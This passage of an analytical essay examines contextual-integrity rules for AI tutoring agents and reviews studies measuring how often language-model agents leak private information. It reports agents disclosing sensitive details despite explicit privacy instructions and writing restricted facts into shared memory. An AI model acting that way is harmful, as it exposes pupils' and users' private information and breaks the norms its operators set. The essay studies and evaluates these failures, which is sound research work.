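Lena's two rules are invented, but Shvartzshnaider and colleagues designed their survey of young Americans about university data to produce real ones. They combined lists of senders, recipients, types of information and transmission principles into about 28,000 possible questions. Using expert advice, they removed combinations that made no sense, such as librarians sending out posts from a course website, and asked the remaining 1,411.

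They turned the approved flows into rules in Datalog, a simple logic programming language in which every query is certain to finish. The central statement is

allowed(context, sender, recipient, subject, attribute, transmission principle)

A rule for Lena's tutor might allow a message when the sender has the role of intake program, the recipient is the hint agent, the subject is a pupil, the attribute is a mathematical error and the principle is confidentiality. Unlike in the temporal logic, "confidentiality" is only a label here. The program that applies the rule checks that the sender has attached the label, not that the recipient keeps the information confidential.

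The rules depend heavily on how much agreement the designer requires. With a simple majority, 315 flows became permissions, almost three times as many as with a two-thirds threshold. The simple-majority system disapproved the other 1,096 flows, although a majority had answered "no" to only 645 of them. For this group of respondents, a threshold between 40% and 60% produced the fewest conflicts between the rules and individual answers.

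Shvartzshnaider and colleagues then used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical consequences, to look for contradictions. The rules blocked all 1,096 disapproved flows when nobody had more than one role, but 138 of those flows got through when roles could overlap. For example, some teaching assistants are students, so a rule that let a professor send a test result to a teaching assistant also let it reach another student. Each experiment took less than five seconds on a laptop.

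Software agents are even more likely to have overlapping roles. If one company uses the same agent to give hints and collect material for new products, the agent could receive Lena's mistakes in its first role and use them in its second. DeYoung and colleagues' logic partly addresses this by distinguishing the roles somebody holds from the one they are currently active in. A company could go further and run two agents with separate memories.

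The survey shows that software can easily apply a few hundred norms and find contradictions among them. It doesn't supply the norms for Lena's case, since it covered universities and had no questions about children or AI agents. According to *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems*, a follow-up that also uses Datalog, such a system can guarantee that it allows exactly those flows that adhere to the norms it was given. If most people approve of an unfair flow, the system will permit it. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues also intended the rules to change automatically as people's answers did, so the software would have the same gradual drift that Diamantis predicts for the courts.

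### What kind of participant is an agent?

The formula needs a sender and a recipient, and it isn't obvious that a tutoring agent is either. The agent might be only a channel, like the postal service, or it might be a recipient, like a teacher who reads a pupil's note. Or it might act as Lena's representative, like a parent who phones the school on her behalf.

The financial law GLBA defines a consumer as either the individual or that person's legal representative, so DeYoung and colleagues had to replace "send" throughout their version of the law with a broader term that let a representative stand in for the sender or recipient. Applying this carelessly to tutoring would be dangerous, because if a company's agent always counted as Lena's representative, the rules would treat the company's sale of her messages as Lena sharing her own information.

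The most workable test is whether the agent reads the message and writes something based on it. An agent that does is a recipient, even if it stores nothing, because it can pass on what it has read. A program that forwards encrypted text it can't read is a channel. By this test, almost every tutoring agent is a recipient, and so is a language model that reads the original message to remove the names. An agent should count as Lena's representative only while it carries out a specific request from her, such as telling the nurse about her pills.

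Treating the agent as the recipient does not settle who is responsible for what it does. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, describe language models as "arbiters of information flows" and observe that their governance is at an early stage compared with that of people and human-led institutions. A rule should therefore specify both the agent's role and the company that runs it. If the tutor moved its hint agent to another supplier's servers, the recipient would change even though the agent's role stayed the same, and somebody would have to approve the flow again.

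### Who decides what a sentence is about?

DeYoung and colleagues never defined contains(m, q, t). They considered it too complex to work out mechanically what types of information a raw message contains, so they left this to people. Every clause they formalised in the two laws, except one in GLBA, depends on this predicate.

A single sentence can contain several types of information. "I missed fractions because I was scared to come to school" is about the pupil's attendance, her fear and a gap in her knowledge. All three have to satisfy the rules, so the strictest norm applies to the whole sentence, and the agent that plans her lessons might never be told about the gap. A program could instead split the sentence and pass on only "missed the lessons on fractions".

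Language models can now do this sorting and splitting, though they make mistakes. Letting the sender tag the messages also creates a conflict of interest. A company that wants to sell messages has a reason to classify "I didn't take my pills today" as small talk, so someone outside the company should check a sample of the tags.

The safest rule for messages between agents is to avoid free text. The report forms in ITAS, the quantum computing tutor, still accept any words. Suppose a form instead offered a list of forty common mistakes with fractions and a box for the number of times each had occurred. The designer would know the type of every entry in advance, and an agent could not enter a remark about pills. But the tutor would lose whatever was unusual about a pupil's mistake, which is sometimes what a good teacher notices first. The form also would not limit what the first agent sees,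 because that agent has to read Lena's own words.

### Conditions that come after delivery

When the tutor sends Lena's mistake to the hint agent, it can't check whether the agent will delete it later. Datta and colleagues therefore let each condition be true, false or unknown. A condition may be unknown because it concerns the future, depends on somebody's purpose or belief, or requires records in a database that the checking program can't read.

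Their solution is to audit the logs repeatedly. A program called *reduce* takes a policy and a log, checks every condition it can, and returns the rest. For Lena's message, it might confirm the roles and the type of information at 4 p.m. and return "the hint agent deletes this by 5 p.m." When it runs again after 5 p.m., the log should show whether the agent deleted it. Datta and colleagues tested the method against the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule, using simulated hospital logs. An agent could also run the program before sending a message to list the conditions that would still have to be met.

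According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), Barth and colleagues could state norms in a rich logic but enforce them only in a much simpler one, which cannot express "for every pupil". Later versions can enforce norms of that kind.

An audit can't determine whether the condition was met if another company runs the hint agent and doesn't share its logs. Even a complete log can show only that the agent deleted one copy. Human auditors check conditions about purpose, and Datta and colleagues offer a second algorithm that learns from experience what to inspect and how often, given the auditors' budget and the loss from a missed violation.

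A sender that can't check a condition shouldn't rely on it. Lena's tutor could run the hint agent on its own servers, or the supplier's contract could require access to the logs. If neither is possible, the tutor should send only what would do little harm if the supplier broke the condition. Version B comes close to that, unlike Version A.

Long chains of agents add a problem that DeYoung and colleagues found in GLBA. The law limits what an outside company may do with information it received from a bank. Suppose the bank gives a customer's details to company X, which lawfully passes them to company Y. The limit doesn't apply when Y passes them to company Z, because Y didn't get them from a bank. DeYoung and colleagues call this a loophole and propose a rule that covers any information that originally came from a bank, however many companies have handled it. Rules for a tutor should do the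 same for anything that originally came from a lesson, or the protection will disappear after two or three agents.

### Flows that no norm covers

No school has ever had a staff member who read and remembered every mistake by every pupil. A rule-checking program will therefore often find no entrenched norm for a tutoring agent that does this.

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* sets out the current procedure for applying contextual integrity step by step. An information flow may conform to the norms, breach one, or fall into a "lacuna", where no norm applies. A lacuna, like a breach, calls for a full evaluation.

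A program can detect a gap in the rules, but people have to weigh the purposes of education to decide how to fill it. It is probably best to follow HIPAA's default and block the flow until someone has evaluated it, then add the decision as a new rule. For example, the school's placement agent would receive nothing until the school had consulted parents and pupils and decided whether practice exercises may influence which class a child joins. Blocking can harm a child who needs help, so rules like the one for Sam's alert have to exist before the system goes into use.

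New rules will also become outdated. Tschantz, in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, asks how a classroom discussion board that enforces today's educational norms could adapt once online courses have changed those norms, and proposes formal models of how norms change over time. A project report by Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, lists progress on enforcing norms that restrict flows and on how a context's purpose makes its norms legitimate, but calls for more work on how contexts form and what determines their purposes. These remaining questions are the harder ones for AI tutoring, since people disagree about whether it is teaching, commerce or both.

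### Should use be a sixth parameter?

Anupam Datta's proposal to add *use* to the five parameters looks stronger when one tries to write the rules. Nissenbaum has grown more sympathetic to it, partly because a firm that norms would forbid to receive certain data can buy the company that holds it. Similarly, a firm's product design team can open the hint agent's records, perhaps without any message passing between agents, and a rule about sending would then not apply. Datta and colleagues' logic avoids this problem because it covers uses as well as transmissions.

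A sixth parameter for purpose is arguably unnecessary because purpose already fits into the transmission principle. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues included "to improve the learning experience" as a transmission principle in their survey. Every extra parameter also multiplies the number of possible rules. Adding a parameter with five kinds of use would have increased the survey's 28,000 candidate questions to 140,000. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider still list five parameters in their glossary, though they also expect norms to specify the purposes for which information may flow.

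In software, a separate entry for use seems worthwhile because the program has to check use at a different time. The sender checks the recipient once, before sending the message, but the recipient may use the information for a new purpose months later.

The entry would have to be specific, such as "to help this pupil with this exercise", because "to improve the learning experience" could truthfully describe the purpose of both the hint agent and a company designing new exercises. The wording can also be too narrow. DeYoung and colleagues imagine a doctor who sends blood to a laboratory for analysis but forgets to allow for billing, so the laboratory can't charge the patient and never completes the test. They found nothing in HIPAA to show whether the stated purpose of a disclosure binds the recipient's later uses. A tutoring company should state in its own rules whether the purpose is binding,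 and list any later uses it allows, such as telling a pupil's teacher about a recurring mistake.

### Contextual integrity in name only

Researchers who work on language models have taken up CI enthusiastically, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu think most of them have misapplied it. They examined nine studies, four on chatbots and five on agents that carry out tasks such as writing emails. Only one, by Cheng and colleagues, treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information. The others replaced appropriateness with something easier to measure:

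- Leakage: Hartmann and colleagues counted how many private entities, such as names and places, a local model revealed when it asked a remote model for help.
- Data minimisation: Bagdasaryan and colleagues defined private information as whatever the agent's task doesn't require, and gave the agent access only to the rest.
- Legal compliance: Fan and colleagues tested whether models could judge flows by statutes such as HIPAA.

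Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reply to the last of these with the example of a photograph taken on a train, which may be legal but still violate the privacy of the person in it. They also object that most of the studies use "context" to mean the details of a particular task. This leaves out the social purposes that determine whether a norm is legitimate under CI.

Lena's messages show that the substitutes are useful, and also where they fail.

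| Test | What it gets right | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text leak names or places? | Removes her name and school | Version A, to a toy company |
| Does the task need the information? | Keeps the pills remark from the hint agent | Version B, to a company whose task is designing products |
| Is the flow legal? | Stops her school from giving her named records to a company for unrelated purposes | Version A, from her school to anyone, if nobody there could tell that it is hers |

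The test of need is the best of the three and would be enough for many flows inside a tutor. But an agent that designs products does need examples of pupils' mistakes, and the test doesn't cover whether it should have that task or whether Lena's lesson is a proper place to get the examples.

Some of the criticism also applies to older work. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu write that the nine studies look mainly for explicit rules to enforce, an approach inspired by earlier systems based on CI. Among these they cite the 2006 logic, DeYoung and colleagues' version of it, and the project behind VACCINE, which Shvartzshnaider worked on. They don't regard the nine studies as worthless. A study that tests whether software obeys a given rule can be sound, but it doesn't establish whether the rule is a privacy norm or whether the norm is a good one.

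### Are imperfect rules better than none?

Ganesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in 31 papers, selected from 228, on protecting what people type into language models, and in 11 publicly available privacy tools. More than three-quarters of the papers proposed a method meant for every use of a language model, and more than half didn't discuss the method's limitations. All 11 tools were for general chatbot use.

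They object in particular to treating CI as a special case of sanitisation, their term for removing or masking parts of a text. Many systems that claim to apply CI take a fixed set of norms from a law, a survey or the developers' own judgement, and enforce it by deleting words. These systems adapt badly when expectations change or differ between settings. CI might also call for changes other than deletion.

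Ganesh and colleagues consider the reply that an imperfect general tool is better than nothing, because people who had to choose a different tool for every situation might give up and use none. They accept that a baseline can be valuable, but answer that a tool whose protection is overstated may be worse than no tool, because people confide more when they believe they are safe. The students Ito and colleagues interviewed had similarly overestimated how much protection pseudonyms give.

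This argument is much stronger against a single privacy filter for all chatbots than against rules for one tutor. A mathematics tutor has perhaps a dozen agents, which need to share only a few kinds of information. Ganesh and colleagues themselves recommend building separate applications for uses with different privacy requirements. Nissenbaum makes a similar allowance for a hospital's access system, where the circumstances limit the possible recipients and types of information, though she asks designers to stay alert to their assumptions.

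Experience with the two American laws supports modest optimism. By DeYoung and colleagues' preliminary estimate, software could enforce 12 of GLBA's 15 clauses and 47 of HIPAA's 84 with little or no auditing of each transmission. The other 40 clauses need substantial human effort, even though professional drafters had already put them into words. The unwritten norms of a classroom will surely be harder to write as rules. But DeYoung and colleagues found the loophole for information that passes through several companies by trying to formalise the laws, which suggests that a designer can use even an incomplete set of rules to find where protection is missing.

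Rules about recipients are the easiest to get right. Software can apply the rule "Nothing a pupil types in a lesson goes to a company that doesn't teach her" without judging what a sentence means. The rule also works on masked text, as long as the software keeps a record that the text came from a lesson. It would stop the sale of both versions of Lena's message, but it would also block some worthwhile research until a person approved an exception. It wouldn't keep the remark about her pills from the hint agent. That would take a rule about information types and a program that can recognise them. A company that adopts only the recipient rule still helps its pupils, provided it tells them that its own agents can read everything they write.

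## Do AI agents follow such norms when they are told to?

Most tutoring agents are language models, so a developer can put a norm in an agent's instructions in plain language, such as "don't pass on remarks about health". The agent may not obey, because a model can recognise private information and still give it away. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) told a model to be discreet and gave it tasks such as answering an email. When asked directly, the model classed the private details as sensitive 98.0% of the time, yet it leaked some of them in 33.1% of the tasks. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and was mostly about getting the task done.

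Agents seem to leak more in long conversations. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 4,410 dialogues between two agents, and leakage rose up to threefold when a conversation lasted six turns instead of one. More capable models leaked more in this test, but larger models generally leaked less in Wang and colleagues' test, so a tutoring company can't count on a better model to solve the problem. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) had one model hold private information while another tried to get it. The holders shared the information with recipients who needed it and were entitled to it, but also with recipients who weren't entitled to it.

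### Testing agents that several people share

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to a tutoring system, in which colleagues share one set of agents. It uses 265 workplace scenarios built around nine kinds of task, such as scheduling meetings, discharging hospital patients and checking whether a doctoral thesis is ready for its defence. In each scenario somebody has to make a decision, and several people each hold some of the facts it depends on.

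Each fact is labeled by whether the decision requires it and by who may know it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that such tests measure whether information is needed instead of whether sharing it follows norms. Their objection applies to the first label, but less to the second, which depends on people's roles.

In one scenario, Maya is scheduling a meeting that Eli must attend. Eli has cancer treatment on Tuesday at 10 a.m., so Maya needs to know that Eli is unavailable then, but not why. Every scenario has a solution that uses only appropriate facts, so an agent never has to choose between privacy and a correct answer.

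The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, a single agent sees everything. In the other two, each person has an agent that starts with only that person's information, and the agents either send all their messages through a coordinator or write to one another directly. Two rates measure what goes wrong:

- Appropriateness violations are the share of inappropriate facts that turn up in messages between agents or in the information gathered for the decision.
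- Visibility violations are the share of restricted facts that reach somebody who shouldn't have them.

Gupta and colleagues measured the gathered information instead of the final answer. This suits the question about tutoring agents because the text one stage of a program writes for the next is much like a message between agents.

The main results come from 90 scenarios and eight recent models, all with instructions to put privacy first and share only what the task strictly required. Averaged over the models, they were:

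| | Single agent | Coordinator | Peer to peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness violations | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Visibility violations | 100% by definition | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Needed facts gathered | 96.0% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 48.9% | 53.4% |

Giving each person a separate agent reduced the violations, partly because the agents shared less overall. The peer-to-peer systems shared about half as many inappropriate facts as the single agent, but they also missed more than 40% of the facts they needed. A tutoring agent that behaved this way might correctly leave out Lena's pills but also leave out her mistake in fractions, which the next tutor needs to know about.

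The agents often withheld one private detail but disclosed another. In a peer-to-peer run of the meeting scenario, Eli's agent described the cancer treatment only as a prior commitment, but then volunteered that Eli had a medical condition that ruled out one of the rooms. Saying "please don't use that room" would have been enough.

Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and arrangement. This measure is strict, because a run fails if the system shares one inappropriate fact, exposes one restricted fact or misses one needed fact, and a typical scenario has about 20 facts. The single-agent arrangement fails every time by definition, because everyone uses the same agent, which has access to every fact.

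The violation rates are also higher than they would be for one run, because the researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run. The average for one run was 29.3% with a single agent, 17.7% with a coordinator and 12.0% peer to peer. The stricter count is still reasonable for tutoring, since a pupil may use the same tutor hundreds of times.

### Private details that look useful

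The results for different kinds of fact are the most relevant to pedagogical content. The table gives the rates for GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, working as a single agent. The last column gives invented classroom equivalents.

| Kind of inappropriate fact | Example from the meeting scenario | Leaked | Counterpart in a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | Eli is going through a breakup | 0.2% | "My cat had kittens" |
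| Private detail attached to a useful fact | Eli is unavailable because of a cancer treatment | 35.7% | "I missed fractions because I was scared to come to school" |
| Looks relevant but shouldn't count | Parker avoids a room after an argument there | 42.9% | "My twin's in the top group" |

GPT-5.6-Sol reliably left out facts unrelated to the task but often included facts that only seemed relevant. The other seven models had the same difficulty. Working as a single agent, Claude Fable 5.1 leaked 0.7% of the unrelated facts and 88.7% of those that only seemed relevant.

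If tutoring agents behave similarly, the remarks most at risk of being passed on are those that seem to explain how a pupil is learning. An agent might leave out Lena's missed pills because they have nothing to do with adding fractions. But she mentions them straight after repeating a mistake, so the agent could take them as the reason she can't concentrate. Trying to send only what the hint agent needs could then lead it to include the remark. A filter like SRPG, which masks identifiers, wouldn't reliably catch it.

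This evidence applies to tutoring only by analogy, because none of the scenarios is a tutoring session. They involve adults at work whose private facts are recorded in tidy notes, and each decision has one right answer, which is rarely true of the next step in a lesson. People could also disagree about whether a planning agent should know that a pupil is scared to come to school, whereas hardly anyone thinks Maya needs to know about the cancer treatment. The task nearest to education is the thesis check, where GPT-5.6-Sol, working as a single agent, leaked 34.9% of the inappropriate facts, compared with 0.6% when it checked permits for public events. But checking whether examiners are in place is administrative work that has little in common with teaching.

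Gupta and colleagues also tried marking the private details as sensitive. In a task where the agent assigned work to software engineers, this barely reduced violations, from 18.0% to 16.5%. Supplying a cleaned version of the fact, such as "unavailable from 10 to 11", cut them to 4.9%. This is a reason for a tutor to send "missed the lessons on fractions" rather than the pupil's whole sentence with a warning that part of it is confidential. Somebody still has to write the cleaned version, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models have difficulty deciding what belongs in it.

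### What happens when agents share a memory

Tutoring agents need some way to remember a pupil, and a common store of notes, like the database in an earlier version of ITAS, is an obvious choice. Gupta and colleagues tested several kinds of memory with GPT-5.6-Sol. These are the results with a coordinator:

| Memory | Messages per run | Needed facts gathered | Appropriateness violations | Visibility violations |
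|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 58.9% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Private notes for each agent | 12.3 | 54.3% | 13.7% | 10.1% |
| One shared store | 5.7 | 66.4% | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| Both | 6.1 | 65.5% | 11.8% | 36.5% |

With a shared store, the agents sent fewer messages, found more of what they needed and leaked fewer inappropriate facts. But visibility violations tripled because the agents wrote restricted facts in the store, where everyone's agent could read them. They did this even though they had been told "If in doubt, leave it out" and warned that everyone could see the store.

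If a tutoring company's hint agent and placement agent read the same notes, Lena's mistakes could reach the placement agent without anybody sending them. A company that inspected only the messages between its agents would miss this and think privacy had improved. Private notes avoid the problem but make the teaching somewhat worse, because in the test they left agents with slightly less of the information they needed than having no memory at all. The memory in this test lasted for only one task, so notes that build up over a school year could expose much more.

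### Checking a message before it goes out

Wang and colleagues' remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a set of instructions that a developer can add to an existing agent. Before writing a message, the model lists every flow of information the message would involve, using contextual integrity's five parameters. It decides whether each flow is appropriate, gives a short reason, and leaves out or generalises whatever it rejects. Before forwarding Lena's message, the model should list her mistake and her missed pills as separate flows to the hint agent, and reject the one about the pills.

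In the developers' own test of 493 cases, PrivacyChecker cut the leak rate of the model DeepSeek-R1 from 36.08% to 7.30%. The model's average helpfulness fell from 2.58 to 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3. One smaller model's leak rate was 15.91% when it wrote its judgements down and 30.63% when it made them silently.

Wang and colleagues examined the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked information. In 18, the model wrongly judged the flow acceptable. In another 11, it judged the flow correctly but leaked the information anyway, which is the problem PrivacyChecker was meant to solve.

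The same researchers also built PrivacyLens-Live, in which agents search working email and note-taking software and write to each other. With an ordinary privacy instruction, OpenAI's o3 had a leak rate of 17.4% in scripted cases and 24.3% in the live version, where searches failed or returned irrelevant material. PrivacyChecker reduced the live rate to 6.7%. In a further 36 cases that required three software tools instead of two, it reduced the rate only to 16.7%. The tasks of a tutor that draws on chat logs, marks and lesson plans would be at least as complicated.

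*Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, using a separate model to clean the text. Kim and colleagues generated 1.4 million invented records full of private details and used them to train small models that follow written instructions about what to remove. A developer could ask a model to remove health details, or to change "March 3rd" to "early March", without relying on a fixed list of identifiers. The models are small enough to run on a pupil's own device. The best of them fully followed its instructions on 72.5% of ordinary test records, but on only 12.4% of harder ones. Its training data also contained very little like a child's lesson, because Kim and colleagues excluded people under 18 and less than 1% of the records concerned learning.

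Gupta and colleagues tried both remedies on their workplace scenarios, with GPT-5.6-Sol as a single agent under the strict privacy instruction.

| Protection | Appropriateness violations | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, 90 scenarios | 24.8% | 97.0% |
| Instruction only, 36 scenarios | 6.5% | 81.4% |
| Instruction and PrivacyChecker | 6.2% | 77.9% |
| Instruction and Privasis | 5.9% | 74.6% |

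Gupta and colleagues compare the remedies with the first row and conclude that both sharply reduce violations but lose about a fifth of the useful information. The second row makes this conclusion doubtful, because the instruction alone, tested on a smaller sample, did almost as well as the remedies and lost less information. The results for the remedies appear to come from a sample the same size as the second row's, so that row is probably the fairer comparison, and it suggests that neither remedy added much. They don't explain why the two rows differ so widely.

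PrivacyChecker helped a little more when several agents exchanged messages. On the smaller sample, it reduced violations from 17.6% to 13.2% with a coordinator and from 10.3% to 8.4% peer to peer. In both setups, the share of needed information that the agents gathered fell by 4 or 5 percentage points.

### Dividing the judgement, or training it

A company could also give the privacy decision to an agent that does nothing else. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on summaries of meetings where three people discuss a secret about somebody who joins later. The summary must include the public information and leave out the secret. One agent lists what happened, a second marks each item as private or public, and a third writes the summary.

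A single GPT-4o agent doing the whole task leaked the secret 23.0% of the time. With three agents, the rate fell to 5.0% when the second agent passed on all the items and marked the private ones, and to 15.0% when it passed on only the public items. The higher rate in the second case is surprising because the third agent had less to leak. The second agent probably sometimes mistook the secret for public information, so the third had no warning that it was private.

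Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, did the opposite, leaking 24.0% of the time when it received marked items and 3.0% when it received only public ones. A tutoring company therefore can't assume that a safe arrangement will stay safe when it changes models, and would have to run the test again.

Other researchers have tried to train models to make this judgement themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes prompting a model to reason about contextual integrity before it answers, then training it on invented examples. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, which describes the same approach, the training rewards a model for completing a task with only the appropriate information and penalises it for inappropriate disclosures.

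The prompt alone made Mistral-7B too cautious, lowering its leak rate from 47.9% to 28.8% but also its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17. After training, it leaked 31.1% of the time and was slightly more helpful than at the start. Training also lowered the leak rate of the larger of two Qwen models from 52.9% to 33.9% with almost no loss of helpfulness, but it didn't lower Llama-3.1-8B's, which went from 18.2% to 18.5%. These are small models, and three of the four still leaked in about a third of cases.

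Such training may not carry over to new situations. PrivacyAlign, another small model with privacy training, leaked 76.2% of the facts that were inappropriate to share in Gupta and colleagues' scenarios when it worked as a single agent. The researchers think the model's small size is probably the reason.

### Do people agree with the labels?

All these rates depend on someone's judgment of which facts are inappropriate. To check their labels, Gupta and colleagues had IT specialists judge 600 facts from the three IT tasks, with three specialists judging each fact. The majority agreed with the label for appropriateness in 86.5% of cases and with the label for who may know a fact in 80.6%. The specialists agreed with one another more often, at 95.8% and 93.5%.

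The IT specialists' agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants to write norms down. In Shvartzshnaider and colleagues' university survey, by contrast, most flows had no clear majority. The specialists may have agreed so often because they knew much more about each case, including everyone's job and what the task was for, and because they shared a profession. Parents, pupils and teachers might disagree about a lesson however much detail they had.

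In 80 of the 81 cases where the specialists disagreed with the labels, they thought it was appropriate to use a fact that had been labelled inappropriate. Many of these facts were private details attached to useful facts, or weak evidence that looked relevant, which are the kinds that the models leaked most. *PiSAs* therefore counts as violations some things that a sensible colleague would also have mentioned. The rates of 35.7% and 42.9% probably overstate how often GPT-5.6-Sol did something that people would object to.

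### A test for tutoring agents

There seems to be no published test of whether tutoring agents follow privacy norms when they handle student dialogue. The closest is *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), in which simulated students try to trick a tutor into revealing the answer to an exercise, rather than private information about a student.

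Gupta and colleagues have published a tool for writing scenarios in new fields, so a tutoring version would not have to start from nothing. It could work like this:

1. Teachers and pupils write several hundred short mathematics chats, in the few words that pupils really type. Each chat contains a mistake and one invented private remark. Some remarks have nothing to do with the lesson, some are attached to a useful fact, and others only seem to explain the mistake. A few, like Sam's fear of going home, are ones that an adult must hear about.
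2. Pupils, parents and teachers judge whether each part of a chat may go to a hint agent, a lesson planner, a placement agent, the school nurse and an outside product developer. They judge it with the pupil's name and without. Where a group has no two-thirds majority, the researchers record a disagreement and don't invent a norm.
3. A tutoring agent then passes the chats on to each recipient. The researchers vary whether software has stripped the PII first, whether the agent's instructions ask for discretion or state a norm with all five parameters, and whether it writes free text or fills in a form with fixed choices.
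4. The researchers count the private remarks that reach the wrong recipient, the mistakes that fail to reach the hint agent, and the alerts that are missing or unnecessary. Teachers who don't know which version they are reading rate the hints.

The number of chats depends on the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. Suppose that agents with a general instruction leak 36% of the attached remarks, and a five-parameter norm reduces this to 26%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

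(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.26 × 0.74) / (0.36 − 0.26)² ≈ 330

chats with one such remark each. Agents are cheap to run, so most of the expense would be in paying people to write and judge the chats.

The judgements in the second step would also test contextual integrity itself. The theory predicts that people will still object to some messages after the names are removed, and that their objections will depend on who receives them. If most pupils and parents stopped objecting once the name was removed, regardless of who received the message, PII stripping would be a much better solution than the theory implies.
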